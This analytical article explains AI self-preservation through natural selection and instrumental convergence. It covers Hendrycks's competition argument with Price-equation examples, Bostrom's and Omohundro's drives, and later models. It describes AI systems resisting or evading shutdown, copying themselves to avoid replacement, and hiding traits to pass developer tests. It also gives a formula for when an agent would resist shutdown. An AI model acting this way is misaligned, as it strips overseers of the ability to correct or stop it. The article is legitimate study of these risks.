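# Natural selection and instrumental convergence as explanations of AI self-preservation since 2023

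## Why an AI would try to survive, and how the answers changed before 2023

In AI research, self-preservation means behavior by a system that makes it less likely that people will switch it off, replace it or alter it. The system need not intend this. An AI agent that copies its own files to another server before a shutdown preserves itself in this sense, and so does a chatbot that its developer keeps running because users like it so much.

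Natural selection explains why animals try to survive. Those that did little to stay alive left few descendants, and the animals alive today descend from those that did more. A computer program has no such ancestors, so it is not obvious why it would resist shutdown. Two explanations dominate the literature. The first is that competition among AI systems, and among the companies that build them, favors systems that last. The second is that a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can do little to achieve that goal once it is off.

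People who know the technology well still disagree about why an AI would try to survive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told a chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs, then gave it a company email that announced its shutdown and explained how it might copy itself onto the new server. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton concluded, "They want to survive like we do." When the magazine's skeptical writer asked whether Anthropic's model Claude has a survival instinct, Hinton talked about subgoals, the intermediate aims an agent sets itself to reach another goal. But a subgoal differs from an instinct and has a different origin.

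### Selection, goals and what there is to preserve

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs if and only if three conditions are met. The biologist Richard Lewontin set them out in 1970, and *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, calls his version the most influential of several such formulations. Members of the population must differ (variation). Their copies or offspring must resemble them (retention, which Lewontin called heredity). Some variants must also leave more copies than others, or last longer (a difference in fitness).

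Natural selection does not require DNA. Suppose a company offers two versions of an AI assistant and starts with equal numbers of each. If the first grows by 10 percent a month and the second by 5 percent, the first outnumbers the second about ten to one after fifty months, provided that new copies keep the traits of their version. This can happen without any copy wanting anything. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes self-copying programs that evolved to "play dead" in a test that would otherwise have removed them, though nobody would say those programs wanted to live.

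Unlike natural selection, which needs a population, goals can explain the behavior of a single agent. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps achieve something else. Survival can be either. A person may want to go on living for its own sake, while a machine might try to stay on only long enough to finish a job.

What counts as survival is also less clear for software than for an animal. A modern AI model is a neural network, and what it has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers in a file. A running copy uses those weights in one conversation or on one task, and a developer may run thousands of copies at once. A company also releases a line of successive models, each with new weights but with data and methods in common with the last. Closing a running copy leaves the weights intact. Deleting the weights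 ends every copy, but the line may continue, with some of the old model's habits and perhaps without its goals. Lewontin's conditions could hold for running copies, weights or lines of models, so anyone claiming that selection favors survival needs to specify which of these survives.

Developers make most current models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network receives a stretch of human writing and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. The network learns what people write about, and people write a great deal about not wanting to die.

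Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training program changes the weights to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. If staying switched on helped the model earn a high score, that behavior also becomes more likely, regardless of what the designers intended. The writers who first asked whether machines would try to survive had never seen a system made this way.

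### Machines that evolve

In June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler argued that machines evolve too. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", appeared in the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler wrote that watches had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that clocks might one day go extinct, as the great prehistoric reptiles had. He thought machines were selected for their usefulness to people, much as plants and animals were shaped by natural selection. Since people improved their machines daily and gave them ever more power to regulate themselves, he reasoned that machines would eventually hold supremacy over humans, as humans did over horses and dogs.

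Butler gave the machines in his letter no drives, although the letter ends with a call to destroy every machine and later writers often treat it as the first warning about AI. The machines would have no ambition, greed or wants, and would treat their human dependents kindly, if only because humans would still have to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. They rise because it suits people to keep building better ones, so they never have to resist anyone.

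Butler came closer to the modern argument in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). The argument there is that evolution requires struggle, and machines cannot struggle by themselves, so they "have got man to do their struggling for them". Anyone who fails to encourage the good machines and destroy the bad falls behind rivals who do, so competition among users selects the machines. A nearby passage has the machines serving in order to rule, which sounds like a motive, though it would be rash to read a satire as a forecast.

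*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the idea of machines that reproduce and evolve through other authors of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. As Boudry and Friederich point out, many of these writers mistakenly thought that natural selection pushes life toward ever greater perfection, and so they saw intelligent machines as the next step. Selection favors whatever multiplies in the conditions at hand, so anyone making a prediction about machines has to specify those conditions.

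By 1990, researchers in the new field of artificial life were studying human-made systems that behave as living things do. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown in the late 1940s that a machine could in principle build a copy of itself from a stored description, and by the 1980s computer viruses were copying themselves from one floppy disk to the next. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that a new class of organisms would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years. People would design the first ones, which would then reproduce and evolve into something else. Farmer and Belin expected this change to be extremely fast because it would be partly deliberate. Unlike a giraffe, which cannot pass on a neck it has stretched, an engineer or eventually an intelligent program can write an improvement directly into the next generation.

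Farmer and Belin acknowledged that this was still far off. They associated eight properties with life, and the computer viruses of the day lacked at most two of them: stability under small changes and the ability to evolve. A random change to a virus almost always broke it, so viruses evolved mainly when programmers rewrote them. Farmer and Belin still thought the economic incentives were strong enough to make artificial life unavoidable.

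Farmer and Belin thought people would shape the "innate drives" of artificial organisms at the outset. Later development would depend on the forces at work, and war worried them most. Governments already find it hard to agree to dismantle weapons, and they warned that self-reproducing weapons might be impossible to dismantle even after everyone had agreed to do so. As an illustration, they used Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which two sides in an arms race give their satellites more and more autonomy and then the power to reproduce, until the planet is surrounded by a ring of hostile machines that nobody on it controls. Farmer and Belin thus expected machines to have drives of their own, but they left the step from reproduction to a drive for survival largely implicit. They did not explain which traits would spread, or why resistance to shutdown would be among them.

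### Self-preservation without evolution

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro reframed the question in *The basic AI drives*, which starts from a single system that has a goal and acts to achieve it. In the accompanying talk, which he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so shutdown is a very bad outcome by its own standard, and a capable enough robot will act to prevent it. Omohundro held that the argument applied equally however the robot was built, whether with neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

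Evolution had become a small part of the argument in that talk. Omohundro held that natural selection and economic competition both push agents toward rational behavior, since rivals profit from any irrationality they can find. But that pressure removes only the weaknesses that competitors currently exploit. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for all its possible weaknesses and remove them before competitors could exploit them.

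Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named the idea instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as the thesis that some instrumental goals would help with so wide a range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is the first such goal it lists. Bostrom was explicit that this does not depend on having evolved. An intelligent alien would have evolved, so one could expect it to have motives related to food, injury or offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, and might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. It would still have a reason to continue existing, because that would help it do the counting.

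Bostrom also described three ways to predict what a superintelligent machine would want. One can reason from what its designers meant to build, if one trusts their competence; from the human motives it may have inherited, if it came from a human template; or from the instrumental goals that nearly every agent shares. Selection among competing machines is not one of them, though Bostrom wrote that there were "at least" three. Bostrom's example of a human template was whole-brain emulation, but a model trained on human writing also has a human source, though a looser one.

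The shift made the case for self-preservation simpler and changed which assumptions a critic would have to reject. Selection needs a population and many rounds of copying, but it can act on things as mindless as Butler's watches. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments apply to a single machine with no history of selection, but they assume that the machine has goals about the future and plans for them. They also had to specify what such a machine would count as itself. Bostrom noted that software able to duplicate itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, and thought the continuity of its goals might be a key part of its survival.

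Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, simplified the chess example enough that a nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends, and complained that very smart people still rejected it.

### The reassurance of 2019 and two ways to answer it

Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer at Facebook, were two of the skeptics. In their 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they argued that people fear a machine takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two are linked in animals because intelligence evolved as it helped them survive and reproduce, and natural selection built those aims into even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems didn't go through that process, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

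Bostrom had also held that intelligence does not determine an agent's final goals, but he drew a much darker conclusion from it. Zador and LeCun's evidence is weaker than it looks because it concerns dominance rather than survival. Orangutans are highly intelligent and live largely solitary lives, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. Both examples suggest that a clever animal need not seek to rule, but neither suggests that it can be indifferent to its own death, which is what matters for whether a machine would resist shutdown.

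The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Zador and LeCun by granting that AI did not evolve but denying that this matters. In a public exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he described a toy decision problem in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee, a human has a small chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even if nobody has given the robot a survival instinct.

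LeCun replied that the robot would lose its interest in staying on once the coffee had arrived, and that only very foolish engineers would build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. Both replies concern how well people can design goals. They would be just as strong or weak if AI had evolved, so LeCun's argument no longer relied on the premise in the article's subtitle. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, summed up the disagreement as one about whether people can handle the mismatch between a machine's objective and human values. Nobody in the exchange suggested that AI systems might be subject to natural selection.

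That suggestion is the other way to answer the claim that AI "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection." The claim is about the past, but selection can act on any population that meets Lewontin's conditions from now on. Developers already produce many variants of a model, keep some and discard the rest, and build the next generation on the ones they keep. It is unclear whether that is enough to favor self-preservation, but AI's lack of an evolutionary past no longer rules it out.

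The idea persisted among AI researchers. Boudry and Friederich quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in conversations recorded between 2016 and 2019 that if people programmed advanced AI incorrectly, natural selection would favor systems that put their own survival first. The idea lacked a detailed defense until four years after the Scientific American article, when Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, published *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Hendrycks (2023) argued that competition among corporations and militaries could make natural selection a dominant force in AI development.

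## The view that competition selects for self-preserving AI

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures people would otherwise use to shape AI systems. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. If both premises are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even though nobody intended it. Hendrycks expects such systems to preserve themselves, deceive people and seek power.

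In this argument, a system behaves selfishly if it tends to spread its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. An animal's information is in its genes, while an AI system's might be its weights, its code or a habit that later models pick up. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother then mates again sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long. Hendrycks's examples from AI include a chatbot that pleads "please don't turn me off!" and a program that puts a person out of work by taking over a task, perhaps without any notion of what a person is.

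This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but also less alarming. The program that replaces a worker counts as selfish, though it may be easy to switch off. Hendrycks sometimes shifts to a stronger sense, as when he writes that selfish agents will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. This claim about motives doesn't follow from a definition that sets motives aside. The claim about self-preservation is narrower and easier to test. For it to be true, competition would have to make systems that are hard to shut down more common.

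### How AI could meet the conditions for selection

Lewontin's first condition is variation. Hendrycks expects there to be many AI systems, as there are now, rather than a single AI that escapes from a laboratory and suddenly controls the world. His reason is that an army, a company and a private person want different things from an AI and will each adapt it. Varied groups also tend to make better decisions than their members do alone. Hendrycks doubts that this would protect a place for humans, since adding toddlers to a jury of adults does not improve it. By a theorem of the statistician Ronald Fisher, a population also adapts faster the more its members differ.

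AI developers can meet the condition of retention by copying a model, adjusting an old one, or training a new one to imitate it. Even when they train from scratch, they reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before. Hendrycks adds that rapid change does not prevent retention as long as each version resembles the one before it.

In his lecture slides, Hendrycks requires only some correlation between successive versions, so he can say that AI easily meets the condition. But general resemblance isn't enough, because a new model might inherit its predecessor's skill at programming and none of its resistance to shutdown. The appendix to his paper gives a stricter version of the condition, which follows the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith and applies to one trait at a time. The trait must vary, it must help cause differences in how much information individuals leave behind,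 and later generations must retain it.

Hendrycks attributes differences in fitness to the market, where companies keep improving products that sell and competitors imitate them. Web browsers evolved this way within a few decades. Internet Explorer lost its users as websites stopped working well in it, and Microsoft now builds its newer browser on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. An AI system should spread more easily if it is useful, or if it only appears to be, because users reward what they believe to be true or helpful.

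Hendrycks argues that competition selects for self-preserving AI by comparing two systems, one that is simple to deactivate and one that a company has built so tightly into its daily operations that switching it off would be inconvenient or difficult. People are much more likely to deactivate the first, so the second lasts longer. An AI could bring this about by persuading its operators that an easy off-switch makes it less reliable, or by making them depend on it for their success or basic needs. It could also gain the same advantage without trying, as a payroll program does when nobody dares to remove it.

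The example supports a weaker conclusion than Hendrycks draws. A program that survives for thirty years in one firm has outlasted its rivals, which is a kind of selection, but it changes the population much less than a program that a thousand firms copy. Hendrycks's own appendix also has counterexamples to his claim that an AI that does not preserve itself is "by definition" less likely to propagate. A worker bee dies when it stings an intruder, but it protects relatives that carry the same genes. An agent may also do better by giving resources to its offspring than by hoarding them. The software equivalent would be a model whose running copies stop whenever anyone asks, and whose weights spread widely because customers like that.

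### The Price equation

Hendrycks supports his use of Lewontin's conditions with the Price equation, which he describes without writing it out. George Price, an American who took up evolutionary theory late in life, published the core of it in 1970. It gives the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next:

W × ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is the value of the trait in one member of the population and w is that member's fitness, the number of copies it leaves. W is the average fitness, and ΔZ is the change in the trait's average value. Cov(w, z) is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive when members with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term is the average difference in the trait between each member and its copies, weighted by the member's number of copies, and it is zero if copying is faithful.

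Suppose that one agent in five is hard to switch off, that people copy such agents 1.2 times as often as the rest, and that every copy keeps the trait. Let z be 1 for an agent that is hard to switch off and 0 for any other. Average fitness is then 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.04. The covariance between z and fitness is 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.2 − 1) = 0.032, and dividing it by 1.04 gives a rise in average z of about 0.031. The share of agents that are hard to switch off therefore rises from 20 percent to about 23 percent after one generation and about 61 percent after ten.

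If developers test the agents before copying them and discard a quarter of those that are hard to switch off, the relative rate of copying for these agents falls from 1.2 to 0.9, and their share falls to about 8 percent after ten generations. The trait declines if screening removes more than one in six of these agents and spreads if it removes fewer.

Developers could also change the last term of the equation. If people still copy these agents 1.2 times as often as others, but retraining removes the trait from a quarter of the copies, that term is −0.06, which outweighs the covariance. The share then drops from 20 percent to about 17 percent in one generation.

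So whether selection makes self-preservation more or less common depends on who selects and for what. Hendrycks says that Lewontin's conditions make AI risk a question of degree rather than speculation. The conditions establish that some traits will become more common and others less, but not which ones. The Price equation is true of any population, so it can't predict which traits will spread unless someone supplies the rates of copying. It holds both when a company breeds for obedience and when a virus spreads by stealth.

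### Why competition might overwhelm control

Hendrycks expects rates more like 1.2 than 0.9 because whoever does the selecting is under pressure. He introduces the argument with a fictional story in which companies give AI agents broad goals along with constraints. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options, plus illegal ones. It may seldom use these, but it does better when a crime is profitable and hard to detect, and other companies copy what works.

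In the story, people also stop checking the AIs, because oversight costs money and seems wasteful after months without a correction. Companies then give their agents vaguer tasks, bank accounts, control of other AIs and the power to hire and fire. Once AIs run the projects that develop new AIs, people have little influence over what the next generation inherits. Evolution could then be very fast, because it depends on the number of generations, and Hendrycks imagines several generations of AI within minutes.

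War could add to this pressure even if everyone sees the danger. Hendrycks supposes that a country's leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their autonomous weapons, and a 100 percent chance of losing the war without those weapons. The leaders may well accept the risk, and their enemies face the same choice.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and was better and more versatile, but much harder to understand. The builders of large language models did not foresee some of the abilities that users found after release, such as giving instructions for making bombs. At each of these steps, developers gave up transparency and control for performance. This history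 supports the general claim that competition can make people accept systems they understand less well. It gives little direct support to the claim about self-preservation, because an opaque model is no harder to unplug than a transparent one.

According to Hendrycks, selection pressure is stronger if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many different kinds, and if competition is intense. He thinks all three are likely, but he says that economic and international coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competitive struggle and so thwart natural selection.

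### Why cooperation might not extend to people

Natural selection has produced altruism as well as cruelty. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for others in their group that failed to feed, and people often make sacrifices to help strangers. Hendrycks reviews the known explanations for such behavior and argues that most of the mechanisms they describe would lead AIs to cooperate with one another and exclude people.

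The simplest mechanism for cooperation is reciprocity, in which one animal helps another because the other is likely to return the favor, or because a good reputation brings help from third parties. This works only if the other party has something to offer. Hendrycks thinks that people will eventually have as little to offer advanced AIs as ravens have to offer people, and that the AIs would trade favors among themselves.

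Kin selection explains why animals help their relatives, who carry many of the same genes. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads when r × b is greater than c, where r is the relatedness of helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. If the helper loses one offspring and the recipient gains four, relatedness has to exceed a quarter. (Hendrycks's paper has the inequality the wrong way round, but his argument works with the correct one.) People and AIs have almost no relatedness, so hardly any benefit to people would be large enough to outweigh the cost to an AI of helping them. Two copies of one model are more closely related than any siblings. Hendrycks remarks that people are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

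Selection between groups is no more reassuring. Groups whose members help each other may beat groups whose members don't, but Hendrycks expects AI-only groups to beat mixed groups of AIs and humans once the humans slow the mixed groups down. Selection between groups can also worsen relations between them, as with chimpanzees, which cooperate within their own troop but attack other troops mercilessly.

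Hendrycks argues that expecting a very intelligent AI to see that harming people is wrong, and so not do it, rests on three assumptions. Reason must be able to discover moral truths, those truths must be good for humans when AIs apply them, and the AIs must act on them. Each assumption is open to doubt. An AI that aimed at the greatest total pleasure might replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy, and one that followed Kant might refrain from killing or deceiving us without caring how our lives went. Hendrycks doesn't claim to refute any of the assumptions, but he thinks it would be folly to bet the future on all of them. He has more hope for incentives, an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions, and coalitions of AIs that restrain the selfish ones.

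Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity makes sense for as long as humans can benefit AIs. For now they can, because people own the computers, pay for the electricity and decide which models to copy. An AI that serves them well gets copied more, which is a very large benefit in evolutionary terms. His argument therefore works only if selfish traits spread during this period, or if people lose control over copying for some other reason.

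### Why he counts artificial selection as natural

One possible objection to the view that natural selection will shape AI is that companies choose which models to keep, much as a farmer chooses which bulls to breed from. Biologists call this artificial selection. Hendrycks rejects the distinction between artificial and natural selection in his appendix.

Hendrycks's main reason is that companies have less choice than it appears. A company under competitive pressure selects whatever keeps it competitive, which may differ from what its staff would pick if they had no rivals. Hendrycks counts breeding an AI to be more competitive as natural selection, and on this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection." A developer that breeds out selfish traits may also lose customers to one that doesn't. Some choices also come too late, just as nobody can now shut down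 the internet and redesign it to be secure.

Hendrycks also doubts that breeders can tell which traits they are selecting for. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that changed how the engine ran during an emissions test, so the test selected for passing rather than for low emissions. Human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without getting rid of either. Hendrycks adopts the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's explanation that people with predatory tendencies mostly hide them by restraining themselves when they would be caught, and so pass them on.

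The worked example can include this. Developers still discard enough of the agents that are hard to switch off to lower their copying rate to 0.9, but a tenth of those agents, or 2 percent of the whole population at the start, behave well in every test, so people keep copying them at a rate of 1.2. After ten generations, about 19 percent of all agents are hard to switch off, almost the same share as at the start, but two thirds of them now pass the tests. After twenty generations, the share is about half, and nearly all of those agents conceal the trait. The calculation assumes that concealing the trait does not reduce how often an agent is copied and that the tests never improve. Either assumption could be wrong.

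Hendrycks is right that the mathematics treats natural and artificial selection alike, since the Price equation includes the rate of copying but not the reason for it. But if a company keeping its best-behaved model also counts as natural selection, then natural selection almost certainly dominates AI development, and it is much less certain to make AI selfish. The lions and liver flukes he cites as evidence of selfishness come from populations in which nobody was choosing which animals bred. Boudry and Friederich make a related objection by comparing AI to domesticated animals. Competition between companies doesn't necessarily favor selfish AI either, because it rewards whatever customers and generals want, and they may want machines that stop when told to.

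### Other statements of the argument

A few months later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) included a shorter version of the argument from evolutionary pressure in its chapter on the race to develop AI. The argument begins with the algorithms that recommend videos and posts. When one of these keeps people watching, the platform refines it and drops the alternatives, and platforms that refuse to do the same lose influence. The result is a "survival of the most addictive" dynamic, which doesn't require the algorithm to be intelligent.

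The shorter version is blunter about human control, with a heading that reads "Humans only have nominal influence over AI selection." Its evidence is the history of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise capital. Employees concerned about safety later left to found Anthropic, which also came to see commercial products as necessary. This is good evidence that competition changes companies, but not that it makes their models harder to switch off. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that humans would at first select cooperative AIs, but they expect humans to lose control of selection later, when AIs run most processes and deal mainly with one another.

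Ilya Sutskever's earlier warning about systems that "prioritise their own survival above all else" comes from interviews with the film-maker Tonje Hessen Schei for the documentary *iHuman*, as the Lifeboat Foundation notes. According to the transcript in *Ilya the AI scientist shaping the world*, he did not expect such systems to hate people, and compared them to humans who are fond of animals but don't ask their permission before building a highway. He also worried that an arms race between teams would leave less time to make AI that cares about humans. He did not explain in these remarks how selection would favour self-preserving systems.

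Geoffrey Hinton has given two versions of this argument. In one, from his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in February 2024, AIs compete with each other. If that happened, he said, "they'll start behaving like chimpanzees", and he was not convinced that anyone could keep them benevolent. Nathan Gardels, editor of Noema Magazine, reported Hinton's reasoning that the system that grabs the most resources becomes the smartest, and that self-preservation under competition rewards aggression. However, the University of Oxford's report of the lecture, *Romanes Lecture*, has Hinton saying that digital intelligence "does not evolve" and should therefore be less prone to religion and war. The remarks are compatible if he meant that AI did not arise through evolution but could begin to evolve. The reassurance that Zador and LeCun offered in 2019 did not address that possibility either.

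By 2026 Hinton was talking about competition between companies. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg 2026) reports a talk in New York in which Hinton traced human tribalism to fighting between bands of chimps. He then said that the race to make the smartest possible AI would lead to "things that aren't nice beings towards us, I think." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that language models are interactive fiction, not beings. Even if he is right, selection can act on things with no inner life. Hinton also suggested that someone who cared about humanity's future would make many different bets in the hope of developing better beings. On that view, people could still use selection among AIs for good, and the problem is that companies select for little besides intelligence.

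Yoshua Bengio gave the most detailed of the three accounts. Four years after the exchange with LeCun and Russell, he cited Hendrycks in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* and treated evolutionary pressure as a separate route to dangerous AI, alongside malicious people and instrumental goals. Variation comes from the thousands or millions of researchers, engineers and hackers who alter the code or the prompts and share the recipes that work. Bengio thinks this process "pushes exponentially hard" toward whatever makes a system fit, and that it would probably favor more powerful and more autonomous systems.

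In Bengio's account, survival becomes a goal at a later stage. A powerful system might discover how to cheat by giving itself its reward directly, and might then make its own survival the dominant goal so that the reward keeps coming. Competition selects for ability and autonomy, and the goal of survival follows from how the system pursues reward. Bengio also mentions the survival instinct of animals, and concludes that people should avoid designing such an instinct into machines. His account is more cautious than Hendrycks's claim that selection favors self-preservation directly, and it doesn't depend on anyone preferring to copy AIs that are hard to remove.

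*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a later survey, distinguishes two processes that these statements tend to conflate. It compares training one model to the biological development of a single organism, and it compares natural selection to the choices developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, ban or copy. Training and the market can thus reward different traits, so even if a model learned to accept shutdown in training, the market could still favor models that behave differently.

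### Cowen's request for a model

In April 2023, soon after Hendrycks's paper appeared, the economist Tyler Cowen complained on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that it had no formal model. His post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* points out that evolutionary biology and economics have many such models. Cowen could not see why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80 percent, would reach such an extreme conclusion without one. He was also unimpressed by the paper's anecdotes, including one about a bounty on cobras in colonial Delhi, which he thought was probably false.

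Cowen wanted a model to include two assumptions. The first is that people will, at least early on, reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, as users did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Some people may want a ruthless assistant, but Cowen doubted that most do, and noted that he does not look for ruthlessness when he hires. In terms of the Price equation, he was asking whether the covariance between ruthlessness and reproduction is positive or negative.

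Hendrycks has a partial answer to this. He argues that users can only reward what they perceive, so they will favor an AI that seems helpful over one that tells them unwelcome truths. But an AI can flatter people without resisting them. The first assumption supports Hendrycks only if the traits that please users also make a system hard to remove, as they might with a charming companion or an assistant that knows everything about a business.

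Cowen's second assumption is that people can use contracts to discipline AIs. In what economists call the principal-agent problem, a principal hires an agent whose effort is hard to observe and has to design the payment so that the agent works anyway. If the agent is indifferent to risk, the principal can make it bear the full gains and losses from its work, which gives it every reason to do the job well. If the agent dislikes risk, such a contract costs too much, and the agent will shirk somewhat. Cowen wrote that if AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, and selection would work against the shirkers. This assumes that an AI wants something people can give or withhold, and that it cannot simply take it. Cowen limited the point to the early part of the process.

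Researchers have since modelled parts of what Cowen asked for. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) comes close to the first assumption. It simulates 512 users who run AI assistants in groups of 4 or 64, and the assistants play games in which each can contribute to a common good or take advantage of the others. Users can tell one another which model they use, what general attitude they gave it and how satisfied they are. Less successful users then tend to imitate more successful ones. Selection occurs through human choice, as Cowen wanted, but the traits being selected concern cooperation in the games and don't include resistance to shutdown.

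*Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who decide whether to trust an AI and creators who decide whether to make it trustworthy. Strategies spread through each population by imitation. Both populations consist of people, so the model covers the pressures on those who build and use AI but not selection among the AIs themselves.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) is closer to Hendrycks's subject. It cites him and describes itself as a first attempt to adapt the mathematics of biological evolution to AI. It concerns systems that help design their successors, so the traits of later systems depend partly on how well earlier ones create and spread descendants. At least initially, humans allocate the computing power and so determine which lineages grow.

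*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026) presents a model in which AI behavior affects the growth of the human population and human responses affect the reproduction of AI. Unlike Hendrycks's verbal argument, it accounts for the fact that copies of one model share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit all of them at once. To do this, it uses a model by Brennan and Lo in which each individual takes one of two actions with some inherited probability, and selection favors the probability that gives the fastest long-run growth.

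An example with invented numbers shows why that matters for self-preservation. Suppose an agent that resists shutdown leaves three copies in a quiet period and none in a crackdown, while an agent that complies always leaves one. If quiet periods and crackdowns are equally likely, resistance yields 1.5 copies on average, more than compliance does. But a lineage in which every member resists dies out in the first crackdown, and a lineage grows fastest in the long run if a quarter of its members resist. If copies of one model all behave alike, a lineage can't mix the two strategies, and compliance is safer. People who can respond to a whole lineage at once can therefore strongly influence what selection favors.

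No published model seems to combine Cowen's two assumptions, and researchers have apparently done little work on the one about contracts. No one has measured the copying rates such a model would need, so the choice between 1.2 and 0.9 in the worked example is still a guess.

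## The view that self-preservation follows from pursuing almost any goal

The argument from instrumental convergence applies even to a single machine that has no rivals and that nobody will ever copy, provided it has a goal. Bostrom argues that an agent with a final goal that extends some way into the future will often be more likely to achieve it if the agent is still around later to act. The agent therefore has a reason now to make sure it survives, even if its designers gave it no concern for its own survival.

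Omohundro called such tendencies "drives," meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thought the word misleadingly suggested an inner urge. Most people file a tax return because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file one. A machine could likewise avoid shutdown because shutdown would interfere with its other goals.

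*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) extends the chess robot example. If a roboticist keeps trying to unplug the robot, it will look for a way to stop that person permanently, and its goal, which concerns only chess, gives it no reason to avoid murder. The robot will also resist anyone who tries to make it value checkers, because it would then play less chess. For software that can copy itself, as Bostrom noted, protecting the goal may matter more than protecting any one copy.

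Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the *Instrumental Convergence* page of the book's online supplement, they compare goals like self-preservation to refueling, since drivers with different destinations almost all need to stop for fuel sometimes. They think that current training methods could give a superintelligence thousands or millions of strange preferences that nobody chose. Most of these would go unfulfilled if someone shut the system down or rewrote it, so it would want to survive "even if it has no innate self-preservation instinct". They treat competition mainly as something the machine would try to prevent, because a rival superintelligence might take resources from it or destroy it, whereas Hendrycks argues that competition produces the selfish machine.

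All these writers say "almost any" goal because there are exceptions. A machine whose goal is to turn itself off has no reason to resist shutdown, though Omohundro calls such goals "perverse" and irrelevant to most real systems. Goals that an agent can finish, such as fetching one coffee, are a more serious exception, as LeCun pointed out in his reply to Russell.

Bostrom had already considered an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could check that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification, and then it could check again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent will go on checking if doing so has no downside and it has nothing better to do. If staying on has even a small downside by the agent's own standard, another check will eventually not be worth it, and LeCun's reply then holds.

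### When resisting shutdown is worthwhile

A reason to survive can be weak, and a simple calculation helps show when it is strong enough to matter. Suppose an agent is working on a task worth 100 by its own standard, with a 10 percent chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes, in which case it gets nothing. The expected value of carrying on is 90. Preventing the shutdown would add 10 to that value but use up 2, leaving the agent with 98, so it resists.

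Now suppose that a successor would take over after a shutdown and secure 95 of the 100. A shutdown then loses only 5, and a 10 percent chance of losing 5 costs 0.5 in expectation. It makes no sense to pay 2 to avoid that, so the same agent with the same goal accepts shutdown. In general, the agent resists if

p × (V − S) > c

where p is the chance of shutdown, V is the value of finishing the task, S is the value the agent expects if it is off, and c is the cost of resisting. With the other figures unchanged, this agent resists if its successor would secure less than 80 and accepts shutdown if it would secure more.

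The agent's goal must therefore depend on something that happens after the interruption. A program whose only goal is to choose the best next move in a game loses nothing if someone unplugs it after it has chosen. V and S are then equal, so the program would gain nothing by resisting, even if resistance had no drawbacks.

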